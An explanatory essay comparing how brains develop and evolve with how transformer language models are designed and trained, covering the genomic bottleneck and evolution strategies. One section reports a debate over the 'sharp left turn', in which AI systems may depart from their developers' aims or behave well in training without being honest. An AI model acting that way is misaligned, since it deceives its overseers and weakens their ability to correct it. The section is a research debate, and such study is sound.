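# Biological development and trained neural networks: how evolved, grown and gradient-trained systems differ in structure and adaptability

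## How an organism is built and how a language model is built

Biological development is the growth of an organism from a single cell through gene activity, signals between cells and outside influences. In humans, it produces a brain with tens of billions of neurons (nerve cells) and trillions of connections. An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons. Engineers lay out the units, and a training procedure then adjusts how strongly each one affects the others until the network performs some task well. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained mostly on text.

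Researchers have long borrowed words between the two fields, saying that networks "learn", brains have "wiring" and genomes hold "programs". How well these words fit depends on how each system gets its structure.

### Genes, gene regulation and natural selection

A gene is a stretch of DNA that, in most cases, a cell can use to make a protein. The gene is inert, as Stiles and Jernigan explain in *The Basics of Brain Development* (2010). Proteins do the chemical work, and many usually act together, so the path from a gene to a trait such as eye colour is indirect.

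Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes, but a liver cell and a neuron differ in which genes are active. Other stretches of DNA act as switches for these genes. Proteins called transcription factors attach to a switch and turn a gene up or down. Most of these switches are called enhancers, and in mammals an enhancer can act on a gene a million or more DNA letters away (Levine, 2010, *Transcriptional Enhancers in Animal Development and Evolution*). Transcription factors are products of genes, so genes regulate one another. A cell can settle into a type through a loop in which one gene's product switches on a second gene, whose product keeps the first one on even after the original signal has ended.

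In the early cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, such control turns position into structure. Two transcription factors, Emx2 and Pax6, form opposite gradients across it. Cells with high Pax6 and low Emx2 go on to produce neurons suited to controlling movement. Low Pax6 and high Emx2 lead to visual cortex, and intermediate levels of both lead to the area that handles touch. Stiles and Jernigan describe mutant mice that lack one of the two factors. Without Emx2, the visual areas shrink and the areas for touch and movement expand; the opposite happens without Pax6. The DNA therefore doesn't specify the borders of the visual cortex directly. Their positions depend on the concentrations of these two factors and of at least two other graded molecules identified in later work.

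Natural selection shaped these genes. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable, so parents who leave more descendants tend to have offspring who do too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, long legs help wolves catch prey, so genes for long legs become more common, and the next cycle of selection starts from there. Selection acts on the grown animal, but the animal passes on DNA, which doesn't record anything it learned during its life. The human genome also holds far too little information to list all the brain's connections.

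### How a brain grows

The human brain starts to form in the third week after conception, when signals from neighbouring cells turn a strip of the embryo into neural progenitor cells, which give rise to the brain and spinal cord. The strip folds into a tube. At first each progenitor divides into two more progenitors, so their number grows. From day 42, a growing share of divisions produce one progenitor and one neuron, and the neuron never divides again. Stiles and Jernigan put the end of neuron production in the cortex at about day 108, while a later review, *Human models for human diseases*, puts it at weeks 20 to 24 of gestation. By either estimate, the cortex gains nearly all its neurons months before birth.

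Most new neurons form deep inside the brain, next to its fluid-filled cavities, and then migrate outward along fibres that the progenitors extend to the brain's surface. This migration begins around the eighth week and peaks around the eighteenth, according to *Metabolic changes in mTOR pathway-associated cortical malformation*. Early arrivals settle in the deepest of the cortex's six layers, and later ones pass them to form the layers above. A protein called Reelin, which certain cells release near the surface, helps signal the neurons to stop. In animals with defective Reelin signalling, they pile up and no layers form.

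A progenitor's surroundings influence what it produces, within limits. In experiments that Stiles and Jernigan recount, McConnell and colleagues moved dividing progenitors between animals of different ages. Progenitors from younger brains would have made deep-layer neurons, but they made upper-layer neurons when moved to older brains. Progenitors from older brains continued to make upper-layer neurons when moved to younger brains.

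A settled neuron grows a long output fibre called the axon. The growth cone at the axon's tip responds to guidance molecules in the surrounding tissue, some of which attract it while others repel it. Axons from the thalamus, the brain's relay station for the senses, reach the cortex around week 22 and spend about four weeks connected to a temporary layer of cells called the subplate. During that time, subplate cells form connections with the neurons that the axons will eventually reach. Normal wiring does not develop without signals from the subplate. The subplate cells gradually die once the permanent connections exist.

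These circuits are active long before the senses work. In mice, waves of activity sweep across the thalamus from about day 14 of gestation. Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits*, review experiments in which altering the waves changed the activity of genes that speed or slow axon growth, and making the waves more frequent enlarged the matching area of cortex. The mouse retina also produces waves, roughly one a minute in the first days after birth, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*. AAAS's *Spontaneous retinal waves simulate optical flow before neonatal mice can see* reports that some of these waves resemble the visual scene streaming past a moving animal.

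In ferrets, patterned activity appears in the visual cortex at least ten days before the eyes open and predicts features of the later map of edge orientations. Kettlewell, Sederberg and Smith (2025), in *Stereotyped Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Spontaneous Activity in Visual Cortex*, recorded this activity for hours and found that the same short sequences recurred. They did not alter the activity, so it is still only a suggestion that these sequences help build the map. Fish and frogs develop in the open and get real visual input at the comparable stage. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* speculates that spontaneous waves evolved to replace this input in animals that develop inside a thick shell or a womb.

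The growing brain also produces more neurons and connections than it keeps. Half or more of the neurons in a region normally die, most of them before birth. One explanation is that neurons depend on supporting proteins from the cells they connect to, and those with poor connections get too little. Synapses, the connections between neurons, are also overproduced and then lost, mostly after birth. Estimates of the surplus vary. Stiles and Jernigan put the plateau at nearly twice the adult number across brain areas. *Dendritic Spine Initiation in Brain Development, Learning and Diseases* cites a count from one layer of one frontal area in 21 post-mortem brains. In that count, the number peaked at age one to two, about 50% above the adult mean, and then declined until age 16. In the prefrontal cortex, the reorganisation continues into the third decade of life, according to *The Protracted Maturation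 of Associative Layer IIIC Pyramidal Neurons*. Neural activity affects which synapses survive, and after birth much of that activity comes from experience.

Lifetime learning, meaning the changes that an individual's own experience causes in its nervous system, therefore begins before that system is fully built. In adults it works mainly by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses, since new neurons appear only in small numbers and in a few places. It also happens over several timescales. The workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) lists seconds for getting used to a stimulus, hours for adapting a movement and years for lifelong learning.

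### How engineers lay out a language model

A language model's architecture, the layout of its network, is normally complete before training starts, rather than growing as an organism does. Most current language models use some version of the transformer, a design from 2017. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The length of that list is the model's width, d. The lists then pass through a stack of layers that all follow the same plan.

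Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and the more closely one token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes in. The second, the feed-forward part, processes each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token that could come next. These steps consist largely of multiplying by weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another.

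Very few decisions fix such a plan. Take a model with L layers of width d. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) sets out the count. In each layer, the queries, keys and values need three square grids of d × d weights, and a fourth grid returns the result of attention to the main list. The feed-forward part usually widens the list to 4d numbers and then narrows it again, which takes another 8d². That makes 12d² per layer and 12·L·d² in all. For 12 layers of width 768:

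12 × 12 × 768² = 84,934,656

Two whole numbers and a few conventions therefore determine where about 85 million weights go. The tables that turn tokens into numbers add about 39 million more, given the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the 1,024 text positions that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Published sizes vary with which weights are counted. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026), which still uses the 12-by-768 shape for small experiments, lists it at 116 million with the output layer included.

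The factor of 12 is somewhat out of date. In many newer models, several queries share one key and one value. If g queries share them, the formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives attention 2(1 + 1/g)d² weights per layer, so with g = 4 the count drops from 4d² to 2.5d². Other models run the same layers repeatedly, as *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) points out, so the number of weights no longer grows in step with the number of layers. The exact proportions of depth to width seem to matter less than the total number of weights. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the error of one with 48 layers of width 1,600.

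### Training, post-training and use

The weights start at random values. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest phase, the model processes text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. The loss would be 10.8 for a model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability, and 0.69 for one that always gave the right token a probability of one half.

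Gradient descent lowers this error in small steps. Write θ for the full list of weights, E(θ) for the error and η for the step size. The gradient, ∇E(θ), holds one number for each weight: the rate at which the error would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Each update is

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η ∇E(θₙ)

so every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the error. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, writes the rule with a plus sign, because the quantity there is a score to maximise, and includes a matrix that rescales the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of the data. In a standard run Kaplan and colleagues made 250,000 updates, using a variant called Adam, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That comes to about 131 billion predictions. Current models often train on trillions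 of tokens, as Grimmer notes.

Training changes only the values of the weights. After the last update, the 12-layer model still has 12 layers, with the same 85 million weights in the same places. Any specialised mechanisms it has acquired are patterns in those values, and nothing in training corresponds to the birth or migration of a neuron.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training makes it much better at answering questions. Developers first train the model further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to make outputs more likely when people or automatic checks score them highly. Both methods normally use gradient descent to adjust the network that pretraining produced. Fellous and colleagues contrast this sequence with childhood, when people learn about the world and absorb their culture over the same long period. In the introduction to a workshop report,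 they say that fine-tuning after pretraining is inefficient and makes models inflexible, though this is a judgement rather than a measured result.

Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay frozen. Fellous and colleagues describe language models as having only two time scales, slow pretraining and fast use without weight updates, which leaves out post-training. A frozen model can still adapt to information in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, but the effects disappear when that text is removed. Developers can also resume training, though a network that has trained for a long time may have lost some of its ability to learn.

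A language model's architecture is fixed in the sense that it gains no parts beyond those in the engineers' plan, but the weights in use and the amount of computation can change. Many large models use expert routing, in which a layer holds several alternative feed-forward parts and a small router selects a few of them for each token, so most of the weights are unused for any given token. Developers can also prune a trained network by removing weights that contribute little. The context grows as a conversation goes on, which increases the computation per token. In the 12-layer example, the formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives about 170 million arithmetic operations per token for the layers' weights, plus 19 million for attention across 1,024 tokens. A context ten times as long raises the second figure to 189 million, while the layers still hold 85 million weights.

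### Generalisation, flexibility and what survives

Generalisation is success on cases that played no part in building the system. The simplest measure for a language model is its error on text that developers kept out of training, and a harder test uses a different kind of text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages linked from the forum site Reddit and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. Error on the unfamiliar text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with error on familiar text. An animal generalises when it acts well in a situation it has not met before. A stricter test would require that its ancestors had not met that situation either.

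Flexibility is a working system's ability to change its behaviour or structure when conditions change, without needing too much time or data or losing too much of its existing ability. It includes both in-context learning and lasting changes to weights or synapses. A system can generalise well but have little capacity for lasting change. For example, a frozen model may handle a document unlike anything in its training data but retain nothing of it in the next conversation.

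When an animal dies, what its nervous system learned is lost, except for what others picked up from it, though its relatives still carry copies of its genes. A developer who retires a model stops running it, but the model can run again as before if someone keeps the software and the file containing its weights.

| | Organism | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What is inherited | Genes and the DNA that regulates them | Architecture, code and data that engineers reuse; weights usually start at random |
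| What builds the structure | Cell division, migration, axon growth, neural activity, cell death and pruning | The engineers' plan, then gradient descent on the weights |
| What changes in use | Synapses, throughout life | The context and which parts are active; normally not the weights |
| What is lost at death or retirement | What the individual learned and did not pass on to others | The weights, if nobody keeps the file |

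## Whether training resembles evolution, development or learning

Evolution shapes an animal's genes, development builds its brain, and learning adjusts that brain over its lifetime. A language model gets most of its abilities from a single process, the training of its weights, so anyone comparing the two has to decide which biological process training corresponds to. The answer affects what counts as a fair comparison. A model trained on trillions of words looks inefficient next to a child if training corresponds only to learning, but less so if training also corresponds to the evolution that shaped the child's genes.

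### Training as lifetime learning

The term "machine learning" implies that training resembles learning. In this comparison, weights correspond to synapses, experience changes both, and the architecture corresponds to the genes. The comparison has some support because a genome and an engineers' plan are both too small to hold most of the detail in the finished system. Much of the remaining detail in a brain comes from experience, and most of it in a model comes from training data.

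Some researchers use this mapping to draw conclusions about people. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the rules of grammar from it alone, so they must be born with a Universal Grammar that limits which grammars they consider. According to *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026), the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton both think language models refute this argument. On this view, if a network can acquire grammar without any built-in settings, a child could too.

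The mapping is weakest at the starting state. A newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure, while pretraining starts from random weights. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, accepts that language models are blank slates in ways that humans are not.

Training resembles development even less. Chomsky's followers describe language acquisition as maturation, in which hearing speech triggers a process whose outcome is largely settled in advance, as food lets an organ grow without determining its shape. A network's random initial weights contain no plan for what it will become. The same initial weights could end up producing Dutch or computer code, depending on the training text.

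### Training as evolution

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro conclude that training is a very fast kind of evolution. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of creatures. "Darwinian" creatures are born with fixed behaviour shaped by natural selection. "Skinnerian" creatures also learn from reward and punishment, "Popperian" ones can try out actions in imagination, and "Gregorian" ones use tools such as language. They place a trained model at the bottom, with the Darwinian creatures, because it starts as noise and a long process of elimination fits it to an environment made of text.

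Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use the example of a Dutch contraction. Speakers can shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "das goed", but they can't shorten the last two words of "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"). Nobody teaches children this. Weight settings that permit the wrong contraction predict Dutch text slightly worse, so training gradually moves the model away from them. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro compare the result to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits. If they are right, a model's mastery of grammar is not evidence for or against the idea that children need a Universal Grammar, because the model's training took the place of the evolution that gave humans one.

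The essay also appeals to timescale. A person would need about 2,855 years to read everything in GPT-3's training data. This figure came from ChatGPT, and it matches 300 billion words read nonstop at 200 words a minute. That is far longer than a lifetime but only about 100 human generations, and the essay puts the evolution of human language at tens to hundreds of thousands of years. Counting each weight update as a generation gives a different answer. The essay refers to billions of updates, whereas the standard run that Kaplan and colleagues described had 250,000. Training lasts about 100 generations or 250,000, depending on the unit, so it's hard to see how timescale could settle the question.

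A bigger problem for the comparison with evolution is that training works by a different mechanism. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call each step of gradient descent a small mutation, but mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, while a gradient step is calculated to reduce the error. Ordinary training also has no population of competing variants, only a single set of weights that changes step by step.

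The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy holds a looser version of the view. In an October 2025 post reproduced by MarketNews, he called pretraining "our crappy evolution" because of the role it plays. A network with billions of weights needs a reasonable starting point before it can learn much from rewards, and animals get theirs from evolution. Karpathy doesn't think the processes themselves are alike. In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that developers train models to imitate humans and their internet data, not by evolution.

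The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected even to the looser version. According to TheZvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel argued that everything evolution passes on must fit into DNA, so evolution produces a way of learning rather than a body of knowledge. Pretraining produces a great deal of knowledge and also some ability to learn, in the form of in-context learning. It therefore does part of what evolution does for an animal and part of what schooling does.

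### Selection by engineers

A language model also has a history before its training begins. Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that two processes optimise it. The first is gradient descent, which sets the weights of each model. In the second, engineers try out many models, compare their scores on benchmarks (standard tests), and base the next generation on the best performers. Some changes between generations are small, such as a different number of layers, and others are large, such as the move to the transformer.

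This outer process satisfies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection fairly well. Designs differ, the differences affect which designs other engineers adopt, and later models inherit the layout and code of earlier ones. But Chemla and Nefdt acknowledge that the process isn't blind, because engineers usually have a reason to expect that a change will help. Its scale is also uncertain. Chemla and Nefdt reach "millions" of tested models by multiplying thousands of labs by dozens or hundreds of models a year over a few decades. Large language models haven't existed that long, so the total must include much earlier and smaller programs.

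Chemla and Nefdt use the argument against Piantadosi's conclusion. When a benchmark shows that models fail at some point of grammar, developers work on it, and models that pass the benchmark get more attention. Success at grammar therefore can't show that an unbiased learner would pick grammar up from text, because engineers have spent years selecting learners that do. The selected learners have biases, which came from this selection. How much this matters depends on how strongly tests of grammar influenced the choice of architecture, which Chemla and Nefdt don't measure.

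Chemla and Nefdt argue that models trained on ordinary human languages end up accepting some patterns that no human language could have. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro predict that a trained model will learn a new human language quickly but struggle with an artificial one that violates Universal Grammar. If Chemla and Nefdt are right, training and human evolution have converged less than that prediction requires.

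### Arguments that the analogy fails

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with evolution because most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become capable across many fields while the methods for keeping them aligned with human aims stop working. People who expect it often point to human history, in which abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

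Pope attributes that explosion to a flaw in how evolution works. Each generation of animals performs billions of steps of learning, but the learning is lost when they die, leaving only a slight shift in which genes are common. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion of them per generation of selection. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, some of this learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, assuming that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. The update rate and the surviving share are both guesses, but culture would still be faster if the result were 10,000 times too high.

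Unlike evolution, AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the resulting weights. Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4's design used as much computation as its final run, and notes that OpenAI predicted some of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. To repeat evolution's pattern, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective did not include human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that built it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope concludes that human evolution is no evidence for a sudden jump in AI. Fast progress could still come from AI systems that help with AI research or gather their own training data, but Pope treats these as separate mechanisms that researchers can study directly.

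AI systems lose some of what they learn too. Pope concedes that developers train each new model from scratch, so they carry over only code, data and text that earlier models wrote. A model also loses what it picks up in context, but its weights remain.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online resource for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that natural selection and gradient descent change different things. Natural selection alters a small genome, which has to produce an entire brain, and it can add only a few bits of information per generation. Gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for each of billions of weights on every batch of text. Both processes, however, adjust inner parts according to outward results, without any understanding of what those parts do.

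The supplement applies this to friendship and honesty. Looking like a good friend helped early humans survive. A genome is too small to encode complete instructions for faking friendship, so genes that made people into real friends were a simple solution. People also had to appear honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it relies less on such shortcuts. The supplement therefore predicts that even a model trained in a simulated tribe of hunter-gatherers would not end up with human values. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much more strongly selection favours simple solutions than gradient descent does, and the supplement itself describes biologists as still exploring guesses about how these traits evolved.

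Pope and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* both argue that evolution and AI training differ, but they draw very different conclusions. Many people who worry about AI point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction and yet produced people who care about other things. Pope replies that, because the processes differ, this mismatch is no evidence that AI systems will depart from their developers' aims. The supplement says that, because the processes differ, there is no reason to expect AI systems to share human kindness. Both claims can be true, because if the analogy fails, it supports neither prediction about AI systems.

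Pope and the supplement disagree mainly about what to expect without the analogy. Pope expects alignment methods mostly to keep working as systems improve, partly because developers can experiment on current ones. The supplement predicts that many different inner arrangements could produce the same good behaviour in training, and that few of them include honesty for its own sake. Neither expectation follows from the size of a genome or the number of updates in a lifetime, so the evidence would have to come from trained models.

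### The mathematics of a random mutation

A gradient step is not a mutation, but the two are mathematically connected. One mutation procedure adds independent random numbers to all D weights of a network at once, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It keeps the change if the error falls and otherwise restores the old weights.

If σ is small enough, the error around the current weights is close to a straight slope. Only the part of the mutation that lies along the gradient then affects the error. Call this part σu, where u is a random number from a bell curve φ(u) with standard deviation 1. The mutation survives when u is negative, so the average movement along the gradient, per trial, is

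σ × ∫ u φ(u) du, taken from −∞ to 0 = −σ/√(2π) ≈ −0.4σ

In every other direction, survival doesn't depend on which way the mutation went, so movements one way and the other cancel out on average. The average step is therefore

−(σ/√(2π)) × ∇E/|∇E|

This points in exactly the same direction as a step of ordinary gradient descent. One difference is that its length doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

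Most of the movement that mutation produces is sideways rather than downhill. A mutation moves each of the D weights by about σ, so its total length is about σ√D, or 1,000σ when D = 1,000,000. Half of all mutations survive, and a surviving one moves about 0.8σ downhill on average, so it moves about 1,250 times as far sideways. Progress eventually overtakes this sideways movement because it grows in proportion to the number of trials n, while random sideways movements partly cancel and grow only with √n. Setting total progress, 0.4σn, equal to total sideways movement, σ√(nD/2), shows that this happens after about πD trials, or 3.1 million here, if the slope keeps the same direction for that long. Gradient descent gets all million slopes from one calculation, which takes roughly three times as much computation as a single evaluation, and it has no sideways movement when it uses the full data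 set.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) derives this result and a more general one, in which a mutation that raises the error by ΔE survives with probability e^(−βΔE), where β sets how strict selection is. For finite β, the average path is that of ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. As β becomes infinite, only mutations that don't raise the error survive, which gives the formula above, with random noise of variance σ²/2 per weight at each trial.

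Whitelam and colleagues' proof that evolution by mutation can match gradient descent covers any architecture and needs only one network that mutates repeatedly, not a population. The error must be a fixed function of the weights, and the mutations must be small. The match holds only for the average over many independent runs from the same starting point, and individual runs fluctuate around it. In a test on a network with 90 weights that learned a sine wave, the average of 1,000 runs closely followed the path of gradient descent, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. A deeper network with 7,489 weights gave a similar result with 100 runs. With larger mutations the paths diverged, although the networks could still learn. With very large mutations, they did not learn on any practical timescale. The proof doesn't cover procedures in which networks exchange weights or mutations alter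 the architecture.

### Language models trained by mutation

Until recently, most researchers assumed that random mutation could not work on billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it can, at least for fine-tuning a pretrained model. They used an evolution strategy, which in their version works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each.
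2. Score each copy on the task, then convert the score to Z, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average.
3. Multiply each copy's noise by its Z, average the results, and move the original model a small distance in that direction.

Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, their method raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points. Two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, gained 17.9 and about 21.4 points with the same number of scored examples. The smallest model went from 0.1% to 14.4%, while the gradient methods left it at 0.5% or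 below.

That large lead did not recur in a later comparison. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a newer model with 4 billion weights and got 75.1% on Countdown with an evolution strategy and 74.5% with GRPO. Although the scores were similar, the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. It noticeably changed nearly all the weights, while GRPO left about 88% of them almost unchanged.

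Most of that distance was random wandering. If T is the number of updates and α the step size, chance alone should produce a squared distance of α²TD/N. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, D = 4 billion and N = 30, the formula predicts a distance of about 87, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28. After 400 updates it predicts 173, and they measured 173.00. The model had become much better at its task, but the useful part of the movement was too small to show up in the total.

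Changes this large can weaken a model's earlier abilities. After training on four tasks in a row, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of instruction-following, the score rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also found that the two methods performed almost equally well on mathematics and reasoning, but that the evolution strategy caused a significant loss of earlier abilities. They attribute this loss to the larger and more widespread changes it makes to the model.

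Evolution strategies resemble survival of the fittest less than their name suggests. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of the 30 altered copies did better than the original. In a run on small Sudoku puzzles with a 7-billion-weight model, the share fell to about zero partway through training, yet the original kept improving. Once a model is well tuned, noise of this size damages it by a similar amount in almost any direction. The copies' scores still differ slightly, and a copy that is damaged less has usually moved in a better direction. Subtracting the group's average score removes the shared damage and leaves the differences that indicate which directions are better.

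Dailey and colleagues also tried noise small enough for some copies to beat the original, but training went more slowly because small accidental differences in score obscured the useful ones. Following only the best of the 30 copies worked less well than using the weighted average. They calculate that the average moves the model about 15,000 units sideways (√(7 billion/30)) for each unit of progress. Their equations put the average movement along the gradient, so although they call this a new kind of optimisation, different from gradient descent, the novelty is mostly in how much noise a language model can tolerate.

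No biological process corresponds to the averaging step, which would mean combining the genes of 30 siblings with negative weights for the less successful ones. A population also gains nothing from mutations if every mutant offspring does worse than its parents. An evolution strategy is better understood as a way to estimate a gradient from random trials.

Work on more efficient versions supports this reading. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each grid of weights from a few short lists of numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The sum over many copies can still change the grid in every direction, and the method pretrained a language model that calculates only with whole numbers. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) proved that EGGROLL's average update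 exactly recovers the gradient when the objective is quadratic, meaning a simple bowl or dome. In a simplified model, this method of building noise adds only 0.098% to the random variation at a width of 4,096.

### What the shared direction leaves out

Mathematically, small random mutations with selection move, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent. But this direction is in the space of whatever mutates, which is the weights in all these experiments and the genome in animals. In animals, development lies between the genome and the brain.

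Natural selection and gradient descent can produce very different brains even when both reduce the same error E, because selection changes the brain's connections only through the genome. As a simplified case, suppose that a genome consists of G numbers, which development turns into D connection strengths θ. Let J be the matrix of how much each connection changes when each number in the genome changes slightly. If ∇E is the gradient of E with respect to the connections, the gradient with respect to the genome is Jᵀ∇E. Selection on small mutations follows this gradient downhill, so it changes the connections in proportion to −JJᵀ∇E, whereas gradient descent on the connections changes them in proportion to −∇E. With G = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, selection can change the brain in at most 1,000 independent directions out of a million, and development determines which ones.

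Inheritance also differs. In the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, each trial starts from the last surviving mutant, with all its weights intact. An animal's offspring inherit its genes but have to grow and learn for themselves. Learning can still influence which genes spread, which is called the Baldwin effect.

The proof also assumes a fixed goal. Pretraining comes close to this, since the task is always to predict the next token. Fitness in nature depends on other organisms that are also evolving. If wolves get faster, the deer that survive will be faster, and a wolf's old speed will no longer be good enough. Goals also shift when people do the selecting, as on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The engineers that Chemla and Nefdt describe also change the goal, because once models pass a benchmark, developers replace it with a harder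 one.

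## How a small genome specifies a large brain

The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. The rest must come from general rules, chance or experience.

### Counting the bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, so it holds two bits:

3.1 billion × 2 = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes

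For the brain, Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking one target out of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a list of every connection would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome holds, and the list doesn't include connection strengths. It treats all neurons as equally likely partners, although many connections are local. But if each neuron had only 10,000 possible partners, one bit for each would still come to 10¹⁵ bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) also gives a minimum of 10¹⁵ bits, for the cortex alone.

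A small animal's genome can be large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and individuals of an inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A table with one bit for every possible connection would take 302² = 91,204 bits. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits, so it could hold the table about 2,000 times. The human genome is only about 30 times larger than the worm's, but the human brain has roughly 300 million times as many neurons.

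Published figures for the information in the human genome vary, but all are far below what it would take to specify the brain's connections one by one. Zador gives an upper limit of about one gigabyte, while Shuvaev and colleagues give roughly 10⁹ bits, an eighth as much. Both are roundings of the same count, about 0.75 gigabytes. Other figures include both copies of the genome that most cells carry, which doubles the total to about 1.5 gigabytes, although the two copies are nearly identical. Some include only functional DNA. Estimates of that share run from about 8%, for DNA that selection has preserved across mammals, to about 80%, for DNA with any biochemical activity.

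### Zador's argument for innate wiring

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and combines it with evidence about behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a newly hatched spider is ready to hunt, so they have very little time to learn. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig burrows like their biological parents' burrows.

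Zador concludes that much of animal behaviour comes from wiring present at or soon after birth. The genome can't list all that wiring for a large brain, so it must hold rules for producing it. A description that gives rules for producing a structure instead of listing its parts is called an indirect encoding.

The bit count shows only that the genome can't list the connections, which would also be true if newborn brains were wired randomly and learned everything from experience. The evidence that the rules produce useful behaviour comes from the colts, spiders and mice.

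Zador also explains why selection would favour innate ability. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change faster than a species can evolve. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Innate ability and learning often work together. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the content of each map is learned.

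Zador suspects that the bottleneck is an advantage. A small genome may only have room for general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for instance, have similar wiring even though they have different functions. Zador adds that genomes could have been much bigger, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size of ours. The lungfish is weak evidence for this, because much of the extra DNA in such genomes is repetitive. Even 40 human genomes could hold only about 1/15,000 of the information needed to list every connection in the brain.

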